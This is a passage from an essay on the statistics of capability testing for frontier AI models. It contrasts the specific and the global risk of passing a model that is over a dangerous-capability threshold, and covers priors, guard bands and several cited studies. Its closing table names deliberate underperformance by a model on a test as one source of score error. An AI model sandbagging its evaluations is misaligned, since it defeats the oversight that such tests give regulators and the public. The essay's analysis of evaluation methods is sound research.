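The same choice of quantity comes up many times a day in some AI systems. In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) study workflows in which one component writes a candidate answer and another scores it, for example by running tests on a program. The workflow revises and rescores the answer until a rule triggers its release or the workflow runs out of steps.

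Cho and Sun call a task infeasible if the workflow can't produce a reliable solution to it. The workflow may still produce a wrong answer that scores well, and repeated attempts give it more chances to do so. Releasing an answer to an infeasible task corresponds to passing a model that is over the limit.

Cho and Sun distinguish two error rates. The false-release probability is the chance that the workflow releases an answer when the task is infeasible, and it corresponds to the miss rate. The release-conditional failure rate is the chance that a released answer is wrong, and it corresponds to the share of passed models that are over the limit.

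They regard the second as the ultimate practical target because users see only what the workflow releases. But they control the first because the second is hard to control directly. The rule sets the moment of release based on the history of scores, and whether an answer is correct is never observed.

The method starts with a pool of wrong answers that scored well in the past. At each step it ranks the new score against that pool, and it releases an answer only when the accumulated evidence reaches a fixed level. This keeps the probability of a false release at or below a chosen α, however many steps the workflow takes. The guarantee holds only if high scores are no more likely on infeasible tasks than in the pool.

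#### From one error rate to the other

A cap on the first rate also limits the second:

failure rate among releases ≤ r + (1 − r) × πα / (πα + (1 − π)β)

Here π is the share of tasks that are infeasible, β is the chance of a release on a feasible task, and r is the failure rate among releases on feasible tasks. The fraction follows from Bayes' theorem and is the largest share of releases that can come from infeasible tasks, given the cap α. The bound is that share, since all of those releases are counted as failures, plus the proportion r of the remaining releases.

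In the running example, 2.3% of models are over the limit, the miss rate is 30%, and a conforming model has a 97% chance of passing. The fraction of passed models that are over the limit is therefore 0.7%.

The bound depends heavily on π. In Cho and Sun's experiment, 30 of the 178 tasks used for the final results were infeasible. With α at 10%, the workflow released an answer on 77% of the feasible tasks and none of those answers was wrong, so the bound is 2.6%. If 90% of the tasks were infeasible and the other numbers stayed the same, the bound would be 54%. One can therefore infer little about the released answers from a cap on the miss rate without also knowing what mix of tasks the workflow gets.

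#### The experiment

The tasks were short Python problems from the MBPP+ benchmark. A small language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, wrote ten programs in a row for each problem. The input to the release rule was how many of 30 tests each program passed, and Cho and Sun counted a program as correct if it also passed 70 hidden tests. They called a task infeasible if none of the ten programs was correct.

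They compared their method with simpler stopping rules. One rule released a program as soon as the language model's apparent confidence in it was high enough. It released programs on 23 of the 30 infeasible tasks, a false-release rate of 77%. Over all 178 tasks, 37 of the 139 programs it released were wrong, a failure rate among releases of 27%. Another rule released a program only once the score was high and stable. Its false-release rate was 23%, and its failure rate among releases was 8%. For both rules, the false-release rate was about three times the failure rate among releases.

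With α set to 10%, Cho and Sun's method released nothing on the 30 infeasible tasks. This is consistent with the guarantee, but 30 tasks are too few to show that the true rate is far below the 10% cap. A method with a true false-release probability of 9% would have about a 6% chance of releasing nothing on 30 infeasible tasks.

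## How the two risks are connected

The specific risk of 9.4% at a score of 59 and the global risk of 0.68% come from the same prior and the same test. The global risk is the sum of the specific risks at all passing scores, each weighted by the share of models that get that score.

UKAS gives a small example of such averaging. An examiner grades how well a textile keeps its colour, in steps of half a point, and a sample conforms if its true grade is 1.5, 2.0 or 2.5. The true grade is equally likely to be the one the examiner gives, the one below or the one above. A sample graded 1.5 or 2.5 therefore has a 33% risk of not conforming, and a sample graded 2.0 has no risk. The average risk is 22% if the three grades are equally common, but it would fall to 6.7% if 80% of the passing samples were graded 2.0, even though the risk at each grade would be the same.

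### Deriving the global risk from the specific risk

JCGM 106, in OIML's reprint, starts from a joint density f(t, s). It expresses how likely a model drawn at random is to have a true capability near t and a score near s. The product rule of probability gives two ways to write it:

f(t, s) = g₀(t) h(s | t)

f(t, s) = h₀(s) g(t | s)

The first line uses the prior density and the test's density of scores, as before. The second multiplies the density of the score s among all models, h₀(s), by the posterior density of t given that score. In the running example, a score is the model's true capability plus an independent error, so the variances add, and h₀ is normal with mean 50 and standard deviation √(5² + 3²) ≈ 5.83.

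The global consumer's risk is the integral of f over all true capabilities above 60 and all scores up to the acceptance limit A. With the second line, it becomes

global consumer's risk = ∫₋∞^A h₀(s) [∫₆₀^∞ g(t | s) dt] ds

The expression in square brackets is the probability that a model with score s is over the limit, which is the specific consumer's risk at that score. Writing R(s) for it gives

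global consumer's risk = ∫₋∞^A h₀(s) R(s) ds

JCGM 106 lists both factorisations but bases its risk formulas on the first. Göb and colleagues give the averaging form and its counterpart for the producer, which sums the conformance probabilities over all failing scores.

For simple acceptance at 60, the sum looks like this:

| Score | Share of all models | Average specific risk | Contribution to global risk |
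|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or less | 50.0% | 0.0005% | 0.0003% |
| 50 to 55 | 30.4% | 0.14% | 0.043% |
| 55 to 58 | 11.1% | 2.2% | 0.246% |
| 58 to 60 | 4.2% | 9.3% | 0.390% |
| All passing scores | 95.7% | 0.71% | 0.678% |

The total is 0.678%, the same as when integrating over true capabilities. More than half of it comes from the 4% of models that score between 58 and 60, and almost none comes from models that score 50 or less, which make up half of all models.

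The average in the last row, 0.71%, is the share of passed models that are over the limit. Multiplying it by the share of all models that pass, 95.7%, gives the global risk.

The same relation holds for a prior that isn't normal. In JCGM 106's ball-bearing example, an acceptance limit of 1.7 micrometres reduces the global risk to about 0.1%. The same prior and test error imply a specific risk of nearly 4% for a bearing that passes with a measurement of exactly 1.7, which means its chance of being over the tolerance limit of 2 is almost 40 times the global risk.

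### What a cap on one risk does to the other

Suppose a regulator requires that no passing model have a specific risk above 2%. Every R(s) in the integral is then at most 2%, so

global consumer's risk ≤ 2% × share of models that pass ≤ 2%

Capping the specific risk of every pass also caps the global risk. The global risk is usually much lower than the 2% cap, because only models right at the acceptance limit have a specific risk that high.

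A cap on the global risk, by contrast, doesn't limit the specific risk of any particular pass. A few passes with a very high specific risk barely change the global risk if nearly all the others have a risk close to zero. The cap does limit how many such passes there can be. If the global risk is at most 2%, then at most 4% of all models can pass with a specific risk of 50% or more, because 4% × 50% = 2%. But the cap doesn't protect the developer or the public when a model is among that 4%.

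The global consumer's risk also cannot exceed the share of models that are over the limit, which is 2.3% in the example, regardless of the test's quality. A procedure that passed every model without testing it would have a global risk of exactly 2.3% and would meet any cap set at or above that figure. NASA's handbook gives the extreme case, in which every instrument of some type is within tolerance before anyone tests it, so the false-accept risk is zero however poor the test is.

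Statisticians found the same gap when they began testing thousands of hypotheses at once. A biologist might test a thousand species of bacteria to see which ones change in storage, and count a species as a discovery if the evidence of change is strong enough. The false discovery rate is the expected share of these discoveries that are false. The local false discovery rate is the chance that a discovery with a particular result is false, so it corresponds to the specific risk.

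Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, reran the simulations from the 1995 paper that introduced the standard method for controlling the false discovery rate. In some settings the method kept the rate at 5%, but the accepted discovery with the weakest evidence was false more than 30% of the time. Xiang, Soloff and Fithian (2025) simulated another case in *A frequentist local false discovery rate*. By the usual estimate, about 6% of all results at least as strong as a certain value were false, but among results close to that value the share was nearer 20%. Someone who took 6% as the risk for a single borderline result would be much too confident in that result.

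### The acceptance limits under each cap

In the running example one can set a cap of 2% on either risk and see which scores pass.

For the specific risk, the estimate of a model's true capability must be at least 2.05 standard uncertainties below 60, because 2% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.05 standard deviations above its mean. The standard uncertainty of the estimate is 2.57, so the estimate can be at most 60 − 2.05 × 2.57 ≈ 54.7. Each point of score above 50 raises the estimate by 0.735 points, so the highest passing score is

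50 + (54.7 − 50) / 0.735 ≈ 56.4

For the global risk, one has to solve the integral numerically for A. The answer is 65.9, almost six points above the threshold.

| | Specific risk of every pass at most 2% | Simple acceptance | Global risk at most 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance limit | 56.4 | 60 | 65.9 |
| Specific risk at the acceptance limit | 2% | 15% | 74% |
| Global consumer's risk | 0.12% | 0.68% | 2.0% |
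| Global producer's risk | 11.4% | 2.7% | 0.05% |
| Share of all models that fail | 13.6% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Miss rate | 5% | 30% | 88% |

A model that scored 65.8 would pass under the global cap, even though it would be about three times as likely to be over the threshold as under it. The new model, which scored 59, also passes under the global cap but fails under the specific cap.

The global cap is this loose because so few models are over the limit. Out of 10,000 models, 228 are over 60, and a global risk of 2% allows 200 of them to pass. The test therefore has to catch only 28, which it can do by failing just the very highest scores. About 400 models score between 60 and 65.9, and all of them pass, although roughly a third are over the limit. They hardly affect the average risk because more than 9,500 other models also pass, nearly all of them well within the limit.

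Capping the share of passed models that are over the limit, instead of the share of all models that are over the limit and pass, wouldn't help. The two shares are practically equal because 99.7% of models pass.

ILAC warns calibration laboratories in its guidelines that an instrument meeting a 2% global criterion may have a specific risk close to 50%. This is lower than the 74% in the example because ILAC's formula for such a criterion always keeps the acceptance limit inside the tolerance limit. At the tolerance limit, the specific risk is 50% without the prior.

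*Evaluation of Guardbanding Methods for Calibration and Product Acceptance* (Delker, 2021) examines the same formula for Sandia National Laboratories, which uses it to calibrate instruments. If 5% of the instruments are out of tolerance and the tolerance is four times the 95% uncertainty of the measurement, the global risk is about 0.6%. With the same prior, an instrument measured exactly at the acceptance limit has about a 24% chance of being out of tolerance.

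#### Why the same percentage means different things

Comparing the two caps at the same percentage is somewhat unfair. With a fixed prior and test, each acceptance limit has one global risk and one highest specific risk, so the regulator could get the limit of 56.4 by capping the global risk at 0.12% instead of the specific risk at 2%.

Xiang and colleagues argue that no sensible analyst would want both rates at the same level. To apply their argument to AI models, suppose that passing a conforming model is worth 1 unit, passing a model over the limit is worth −49 units, and failing a model is worth nothing. Passing a model with a specific risk of 2% then breaks even, because 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 49 = 0. Someone with these values should pass every model with a lower specific risk and fail every model with a higher one. But if 2% of all the passed models were over the limit, the whole set would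 only break even, which is no better than failing every model.

In the example, 100 models would yield on average about 81 units with an acceptance limit of 56.4, about 62 with a limit of 60, and slightly less than zero with a limit of 65.9.

A regulator who caps global risk needs a much smaller number than one who caps specific risk, and how much smaller depends on the prior and the test. Soloff and colleagues point out the equivalent difficulty in their field. An analyst who knows the relative severity of the errors can determine the right local rate directly, but can't tell in general which average rate corresponds to it.

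### The price in false fails

A 2% cap on specific consumer's risk burdens developers by failing many models that conform. It fails 13.6% of models, although only 2.3% are over the limit. Of every 10,000 models, it fails 1,356, of which 216 are over the limit and 1,140 conform. Compared with simple acceptance, the cap prevents 56 false passes but adds 868 false fails, or about 15 for each false pass prevented.

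Under the global cap, only about 5 conforming models in 10,000 fail, but 200 of the 228 models over the limit pass.

The averaging formula also gives the price of a small change in the acceptance limit. Lowering it slightly affects only the models that score right at the limit. A share R(A) of those are over the tolerance limit, so failing them prevents false passes. The rest conform, so failing them creates false fails. Each false pass prevented therefore costs

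(1 − R(A)) / R(A)

false fails. At 60, where the specific risk is 15%, this is between five and six. At 56.4 it is 49, because a model that only just fails there has a 98% chance of conforming. At 65.9 it is about a third, which means that lowering the limit a little would prevent roughly three false passes for each false fail it added.

The choice of acceptance limit thus implies a view of how bad one error is relative to the other. A limit of 56.4 makes sense if a false pass is about 49 times as bad as a false fail. A limit of 65.9 makes sense only if a false fail is about three times as bad as a false pass, which would be a strange view of a dangerous capability. A regulator who adopted a 2% global cap because it sounded strict would be unintentionally acting on that view.

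JCGM 106 plots this trade-off for the ball bearings as a curve of producer's risk against consumer's risk. The ratio above is the steepness of such a curve. The curve gets steeper as the consumer's risk approaches zero, so preventing the last few false passes adds the most to the producer's risk.

In calibration, a wide guard band can cause even more false rejections than in the example. Delker examines a band equal to the full 95% uncertainty of the measurement, which caps the specific risk at about 2.3% if one leaves out the prior. When the tolerance was only 1.5 times that uncertainty, the false rejection rate reached 50%. Delker therefore advises laboratories to avoid this band where they can, but notes that it is the only option for a one-sided limit when nobody can assume anything about the items under test. A capability threshold is a one-sided limit, and a regulator and a developer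 may well be unable to agree on a prior.

### A more precise test

With a more precise test, the cap on specific risk causes far fewer wrong rejections, and the two acceptance limits are closer together. The table compares the original test with one whose standard uncertainty is 1 point and one with no uncertainty, keeping both caps at 2%.

| Standard uncertainty of the test | Acceptance limit under the specific cap | Global producer's risk under the specific cap | Acceptance limit under the global cap |
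|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 56.4 | 11.4% | 65.9 |
| 1 point | 58.3 | 2.9% | 64.2 |
| 0 (perfect) | 60 | 0% | 63.9 |

With a standard uncertainty of 1 point, the specific cap fails about 290 conforming models in 10,000 instead of 1,140. The global consumer's risk under this cap also falls from 0.12% to 0.02%, so the public is better protected. *Risk Evaluation for Coating Thickness Conformity Assessment*, a paper on epoxy pipe coatings, also reports that a smaller measurement uncertainty reduces both the consumer's and the producer's global risks.

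Averaging nine runs of the test would reduce the standard uncertainty from 3 points to 1 if the runs' errors are independent, because the standard uncertainty of an average falls with the square root of the number of runs. The necessary guard band shrinks at a similar rate. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) derives a similar margin for approving factory processes, where "capability" means how well a factory's output fits within its limits. Without a margin, a process exactly at the required level passes about half the time, however large the sample. A margin proportional to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, can hold the probability of passing such a process at any value the approver chooses.

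With the more precise test, the gap between the two acceptance limits in the example shrinks from 9.5 points to 5.9. Even a perfect test would not close it. Such a test would remove all measurement errors, but the global cap of 2% would still put the acceptance limit at 63.9. The regulator could knowingly pass every model with a true capability between 60 and 63.9, because these models make up only 2% of the population. The specific risk at the acceptance limit would then be 100%.

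Michael Dobbert found this effect in calibration. In Keysight's *A Guard-Band Strategy for Managing False-Accept Risk*, he calculates the guard band that keeps the global risk at or below 2% when a laboratory doesn't know how widely its instruments' errors vary. He assumes only that the errors follow a normal distribution centred between two tolerance limits.

When the tolerance is four times the 95% uncertainty of the measurement, the guard band is about 5% of that uncertainty. When the ratio is five, the global risk can't exceed 1.85% even without a guard band, so the formula moves the acceptance limit outside the tolerance limit until the global risk reaches the cap. At a ratio of ten, the acceptance limit is outside by 36% of the uncertainty, and an instrument that measures exactly at that limit has about a 76% chance of being out of tolerance, ignoring the prior. For this reason, Delker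 advises against using the formula at ratios above four.

A regulator could forbid acceptance limits above the threshold and so return to simple acceptance. Greater precision then has a mixed effect on the specific risk:

| Score | Specific risk, standard uncertainty 3 | Specific risk, standard uncertainty 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 5.5% | 0.9% |
| 59 | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| 60 | 15% | 35% |

The specific risk falls sharply at a score of 58 but more than doubles at 60. It rises at 60 because, as with the repeated score of 59, less error in the test makes it less likely that the score came from a much weaker model. The global risk still halves, because the high specific risks now apply to a much narrower range of scores. A developer who reported only the lower global risk would describe the rule correctly but leave out that a model that barely passes now carries more risk than before.

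## Which population the prior describes

Every risk calculated so far for the new model assumes that comparable models have a mean true capability of 50. Suppose this average covers all models from the past three years, but someone at the regulator objects that only the most recent ones are comparable. Those average 58, with the same standard deviation of 5. Using only those models raises the specific risk from 9.4% to 31%, even though the new model, its score of 59 and the test stay the same. The global risk of passing every model that scores 60 or less rises from 0.68% to 7.0%.

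The specific risk rises because the prior makes up 26% of the weight in the estimate of the model's true capability. Raising the prior mean by 8 points raises the estimate by about 2, from 56.6 to 58.7. The new estimate is only half a standard uncertainty below the limit.

The global risk rises because about 34% of models are over the limit, instead of 2.3%. The miss rate falls from 30% to 20%, but 20% of 34% is still about 7%.

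### How far a better test helps

| Standard uncertainty of the test | Specific risk at 59, prior mean 50 | Specific risk at 59, prior mean 58 | Global risk, prior mean 50 | Global risk, prior mean 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 9.4% | 31% | 0.68% | 7.0% |
| 1 point | 8.5% | 14% | 0.34% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 points | 1.4% | 2.1% | 0.19% | 1.4% |

The choice of population affects the specific risk much less when the test is more precise. The prior's weight falls from 26% to 4% and then to 1%, and the gap between the two specific risks shrinks from 22 percentage points to less than one.

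The global risk also falls, but it remains seven to ten times as high for the recent models as for the whole group. Almost all the models that a precise test wrongly passes have a true capability just over 60. Models near 60 are 6.8 times as common when the mean is 58 as when it is 50, so the ratio of the two global risks stays above 6.8 however precise the test is.

The acceptance limits show the same difference. Under a 2% cap on the specific risk, changing the prior mean from 50 to 58 lowers the acceptance limit from 56.4 to 53.5. Under a 2% cap on the global risk, it lowers the limit from 65.9 to 57.4. With a standard uncertainty of 1 point, the same change in the prior mean moves the limit by only 0.3 points under the specific cap, but still by about 4.5 points under the global cap. A regulator who caps the specific risk can therefore resolve most of the disagreement about comparable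 models by testing more precisely, but one who caps the global risk cannot.

### Building a prior from a sample

Annex B of JCGM 106, in OIML's reprint, gives a recipe for the prior. Inspectors measure a sample of items from the production process, each with the same standard uncertainty ũ. The average of the measured values becomes the prior mean. The prior variance is

u₀² = s² + ũ²

where s² is the variance of the measured values around their average.

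To derive this, the committee imagines picking one of the measured items at random. Not knowing which item was picked contributes s² to the variance, and the uncertainty in measuring each item contributes ũ². The committee then assumes the next item from the process is like the one picked. Since it knows only a mean and a variance, it assigns a normal distribution, following the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the distribution that fits what is known and adds the least information beyond it.

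Suppose the last five comparable models scored 42, 47, 48, 55 and 58 on the test. Their average is 50 and their variance s² is 33.2. The test's own variance is 3² = 9, so the prior variance is 42.2 and the standard deviation is 6.5. With this prior, the new model's specific risk is 17% instead of 9.4%, and the global risk is about 1.5% instead of 0.68%.

Most of this increase comes from counting the test's error twice. The error spreads the five scores out more than the models' true capabilities, so s² already includes it, and the formula then adds it again. If the errors are independent from model to model, one should instead subtract the error variance from s², which gives 33.2 − 9 = 24.2, a standard deviation of 4.9 and a specific risk of 9.0%.

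According to a note in the annex, s² already combines both kinds of variation, but the formula still adds ũ². This rarely matters in a factory whose items vary far more than the measurements err. Here, the test's error is more than half as large as the spread of the models, and adding ũ² nearly doubles the specific risk. One could defend the wider prior as a rough allowance for having only five models, though so small a sample provides almost no information about the shape of the distribution's upper tail, where the limit lies.

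### Stable and free of drift

The recipe requires the process to be "stable and free of drift". In a stable process, the mean and standard deviation vary only within acceptable limits from one sample to the next. A factory can check this by measuring its output periodically, and can adjust its machines when the output starts to drift.

Frontier AI developers do the opposite. They keep changing their process in order to make the next model more capable than the last.

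The five scores above are in order of release, and they rise. The recipe does not use this trend, because it keeps only the average and variance of the scores. A straight line fitted to the scores rises by 4 points per model and predicts 62 for the next one. With a prior centred on 62 and the usual standard deviation of 5, the new model's specific risk is 47%. The same five scores can therefore give a specific risk of 9%, 17% or 47%, depending on how the prior is built from them.

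An evaluator could model the trend and require only that the deviations from it be stable. This is probably better than ignoring the trend, but it assumes that the next model will continue it. Five points can't show whether it will, and a new training method could easily change the trend.

Developers also often make a new model by training an older one further, so many models are related. If the true capabilities of any two of the five models have a correlation of 0.5, the five give as much information about the population's mean as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7 unrelated models would.

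Results from a close relative can still provide a lot of information about one particular model. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, suggest using an older version's results as the prior for a newer version, or a base model's results for a fine-tuned one. They tested this in a simulation with eight artificial models that each answered 30 questions. Adding runs of the original models made the ranking more accurate when there were few runs of the updated ones. But if they added too many old runs (they tried up to 16), the ranking was less accurate than with no prior once more new runs were available.

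In that simulation, an update was as likely to make a model worse as to make it better, which is close to the committee's condition of no drift. If each real update tends to raise a dangerous capability, the older version's results would lower the estimate, and the calculated specific risk would be too low.

Software engineers met this problem earlier. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, study what can be inferred from an old system's record about a replacement that people believe is better. Such arguments have a long history for mechanical systems, but they say that applying them to software brings some challenges. Dangerous capabilities add a further difficulty. The old record is a cautious guide to a replacement that is "better" in their sense, because that replacement fails less often, but it is an optimistic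 guide to a more capable AI model, which is more likely to be over the limit.

### Can a group's rate be one model's risk?

Even if everyone agreed on the population, 2.3% would be the share of its members that are over the limit. It isn't obvious that this is also the probability that a particular member is over it.

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) examines this step in medicine, weather forecasting and criminal justice. One example is Angelina Jolie, who wrote in 2013 that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The number appears to come from the website of a genetic testing company, which said that people with mutations like hers have risks of up to 87% by age 70. Dawid asks whether she was right to treat a figure about a group as her own risk.

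#### From the group to the individual

The answer depends on how one defines probability. Under the long-run frequency definition, the group's rate applies to an individual only if all the members are identical in every relevant characteristic, and frontier models clearly are not.

Someone who defines probability as a personal degree of belief needs a weaker condition, called exchangeability, which means that their probabilities wouldn't change if the members of the group were reordered. In 1937 Bruno de Finetti proved that a person who regards a long series of events as exchangeable must expect the events' frequency to settle at some value and, if they learn that value, should use it as the probability of each event. The members may differ, as long as the person has no information that distinguishes them.

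The scores of the five models above are not exchangeable, because anyone who expects progress would find the scores 58, 55, 48, 47, 42 much more surprising than the same scores in rising order.

A population's rate can also stop applying to one of its members when one learns more about that member. In Dawid's example, a student called Karl is about to take a statistics exam. One could estimate his risk of failing from his results in other exams, or from other students' results in statistics. Both estimates can be reasonable, but they will usually differ. Someone who then learns that Karl is unusually bright can no longer use the other students' failure rate as his.

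An AI evaluator has the same choice between the new model's results on other tests and other models' results on this one. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, tried the equivalent of looking at Karl's other exams. They predicted how often an AI system would succeed on a benchmark it had barely attempted, and took the prior mean m from the model's public results on other benchmarks. Their prediction after n results, of which s are successes, is

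(2m + s) / (2 + n)

The prior counts as much as two test results. Its weight after n results is 2/(n + 2), which falls to 6.1% after 31 results. Even evaluators who started from m = 0.1 and m = 0.9 would then make predictions less than 5 percentage points apart.

Ergun and colleagues tested the method on 79 pairs of a system and a benchmark. For 46 of these pairs, the model had too few usable public results, so they used an average over all models instead. They averaged the squared error of the predictions over amounts of data from 0 to 31 results. The error was 0.2003 with prior means fitted to millions of public responses and 0.1996 with a prior mean of 0.5 for every system, so the fitted means were no better on average.

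This is a warning against trusting a prior just because it comes from a lot of data. It doesn't show that priors are harmless, because a squared error averages over all predictions, whereas a consumer's risk depends on the tail of the distribution. Even with a standard uncertainty of 0.5, the specific risk at 59 is 50% higher with a prior mean of 58 than with a prior mean of 50.

#### The reference class problem

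Using a narrower group does not necessarily avoid the choice of population. Dawid considers the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next year. An insurer can look at people who match Sam in age, sex and smoking, and then also in diet and exercise. The death rate changes with each added characteristic and may never settle, and eventually the group contains only Sam. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem.

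Narrowing the population to models similar to a new frontier model quickly leaves too few cases. An evaluator might start with all large language models, then keep only those from the past year that were trained with a similar amount of computing power by the same developer. This may leave two or three models, which are probably closely related. The broad group is large enough to estimate a rate but includes models that are obviously weaker than the new one. The narrow group is more relevant but too small to estimate a rate.

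#### From the individual to the group

Dawid also works in the opposite direction, starting with a probability for each individual, however obtained, and checking these probabilities against what happens. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. A stricter check requires the forecasts to match the frequencies in every subset of days that one could have picked using only the forecaster's information, such as Tuesdays that followed two days of rain.

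This avoids the reference class problem, because the individuals needn't be alike. If two forecasters both pass the strict check with the same information, their probabilities must become almost identical in the long run. But changing any finite number of the forecasts wouldn't affect this result, so it doesn't determine the probability for one particular day. Also, no forecasting method is guaranteed to pass the check.

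A specific risk is hard to check against a long-run rate for frontier models. Suppose an evaluator gives ten models a specific risk of 9% each, when the true rate among such models is 31%. There is still a 13% chance that at most one of the ten is over the limit, which would look like good calibration. The evaluator also can't observe whether a model is over the limit, so even this weak check needs a later, much more thorough test to stand in for the true answer.

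### Does the population have to exist?

JCGM 106 doesn't require the collection of measured items to exist, and it allows prior beliefs about a one-of-a-kind item (clause 9.5.1.2 of OIML's reprint).

On this view, a regulator can calculate a global risk for a single frontier model. This is the probability, judged before the test, that the model is over the limit and will pass. The dispute between 50 and 58 is then over what to believe about the new model, and the older models are only evidence about it.

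This keeps the calculation usable, but its result supports a weaker claim. Dawid's discussion helps to explain why the committee can't guarantee that its probabilities will match measured frequencies. A person with consistent beliefs must be certain that their own forecasts will be calibrated, but that certainty follows from the beliefs and is no evidence that the beliefs are right. A regulator who believes the mean is 50 will expect 68 false passes per 10,000 models, and one who believes it is 58 will expect 700. If no such population exists, no count can prove either of them wrong.

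Dawid himself tentatively holds that an individual risk is a personal probability, and that others should trust it to the extent that the forecaster's earlier probabilities have matched events. A stated risk of 9% therefore deserves more trust when it comes from an evaluator with a good record than from one with none. At present, hardly anyone can have such a record for frontier models and dangerous capabilities.

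### Mixing the candidate populations

An evaluator who can't choose between two populations can give each a probability. Suppose that, before the test, the new model is equally likely to come from a population that averages 50 or one that averages 58. The global risk is the average of 0.68% and 7.0%, or 3.8%.

The specific risk isn't a simple average, because the score is evidence about which group the model belongs to. A score of 59 is about 3.2 times as likely for a model from the group that averages 58. After the test, the probability of that group is therefore 76%, and the specific risk is

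0.24 × 9.4% + 0.76 × 31% ≈ 26%

This is a small hierarchical prior, with one prior for the model's capability and another for the population it comes from. A score of 70 would be very unlikely under either population, which would be a warning sign that the model belongs to neither. Larger hierarchical priors have many groups, whose similarity is estimated from the data. The fewer results a group has, the more its estimate depends on results from the other groups, which statisticians call partial pooling.

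*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for hierarchical models. It is designed for evaluations that have a nested structure and are expensive to run on the most advanced systems. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares this approach with others. Methods that ignored the hierarchy gave biased estimates of performance, which could make AI models appear to differ when they didn't. On a benchmark for AI agents, the hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates.

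HiBayES mainly groups tasks into domains and subdomains. A prior for a new frontier model would have to group models into families and generations, and there are far fewer of those. With only two or three groups, the data provide little information about how much groups differ, so the result would depend largely on what the evaluator assumes about those differences.

### Reporting the worst case

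Another approach is to calculate the risk under several priors and report the highest value. If the parties agree only that the population mean lies between 50 and 58, the specific risk at a score of 59 is between 9.4% and 31%, and a cautious regulator would use 31%.

Engineers who assess safety-critical software call this conservative Bayesian inference. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes an assessor who states only the beliefs they can justify, considers every prior that fits those beliefs, and reports the most conservative conclusion. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives such worst cases for the probability that a program will run without failure in future.

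*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines ranges of priors with a hierarchy. The paper's example of a range is a coin that lands heads three times in ten flips. One possible prior is equivalent to having already seen two heads and two tails, and it gives an estimate of 5/14, or 36%, for the chance of heads. If the numbers of imaginary heads and tails can each be anything from one to three, the estimate ranges from 4/14, or 29% (one head and three tails), to 6/14, or 43% (three heads and one tail). The paper gives this range as 31% to 38%, which is too narrow.

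The same thing happens when they translate an expert's vague belief into a range of priors. The expert thinks a model's reliability is between 0.8 and 0.9, and they propose one parameter between 8 and 18 and another between 2 and 4. But parameters of 8 and 4 give a mean of 8/12, or 0.67, which the expert had ruled out. Worst cases tend to come from extreme combinations like this one, so a regulator who used this method would have to check what those combinations imply.

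The method was applied to four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on two coding and two reading benchmarks. For each model, it gave a band of possible distributions instead of a single one. Changing the prior beliefs about average reliability moved the band, while changing those about how closely the subdomains resemble each other mostly changed its width.

A band of this kind reflects only the uncertainties that someone built into it. In one of their simulations, the true reliability was 0.586, but the analysis weighted tasks by dataset size instead of by actual use. With 1,900 test results, the three single-prior methods gave central estimates of about 0.573 to 0.575. Varying the prior gave a range of 0.571 to 0.575, which also missed the true value. With that much data the prior barely mattered, and varying it did not correct the wrong mix of tasks.

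For the new model, the worst-case specific risk depends on the upper limit of the range of priors. Raising that limit from 58 to 62 increases the worst-case risk from 31% to 47%, and with no upper limit it would approach 100% at any score. The parties may find it easier to agree on a range than on a single mean, but a developer still benefits from a low upper limit.

### A prior set by the regulator

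A regulator could settle which prior to use by specifying it in the rule. Dawid suggests something similar for parole decisions, where the law could list the characteristics that a risk assessment should take into account. The assessment would omit some relevant information about the prisoner, but its probabilities could be checked against data. A prisoner could appeal on the grounds that the assessment left out something important, but would have to justify including it.

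For AI models, the rule might specify which earlier models count as comparable, how to allow for a trend, and how much weight the prior gets. Two developers whose models had the same score on the same test would then report the same specific risk, and neither could lower it from 31% to 9% by adding older models to the comparison. The provision for appeals would have to allow the risk to be raised as well as lowered, since a developer will volunteer evidence that its model is weaker than the comparison group but has little reason to volunteer evidence that it is stronger.

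Leaving out the prior, as ISO 14253-1 does, is also a fixed rule. It is simple and hard to manipulate, but it understates the risk when comparable models average 62, so it isn't always the cautious choice.

A fixed prior also goes out of date. If the regulator sets the mean at 50 and the average of new models later rises to 58, the official global risk of simple acceptance will still be 0.68%, but the rule will pass over-limit models at ten times that rate. The regulator would need to revise the prior regularly, perhaps with every new generation of models, and each time people would argue again about which models are comparable.

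## Biased tests, shared errors and several thresholds

The calculations so far assume that the test's errors average zero. If the test understates every model's capability by 3 points on average, the new model's specific risk at a score of 59 rises from 9.4% to 32%, even if everyone agrees on the prior.

Metrologists normally correct for such a bias before they calculate a risk. *Bayesian Analysis of Repeated Measurements Affected by a Systematic Error* (Carobbi and Pennecchi, 2015) assumes that a laboratory has already corrected its instrument's systematic error by calibration, so the remaining error has an expected value of zero. AI evaluators can't calibrate a test this way, because they have no reference model whose true capability they know.

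The error of a capability score has at least five sources:

| Source | Effect on the score | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between runs | Up or down | More runs |
| Choice of tasks | Up or down | More tasks |
| Grading errors | Up or down | Checking the grader |
| Weak prompting or tools | Down | Better prompting and tools, more computing power |
| Deliberate underperformance | Down | Further training on the test's tasks |

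### Errors in both directions

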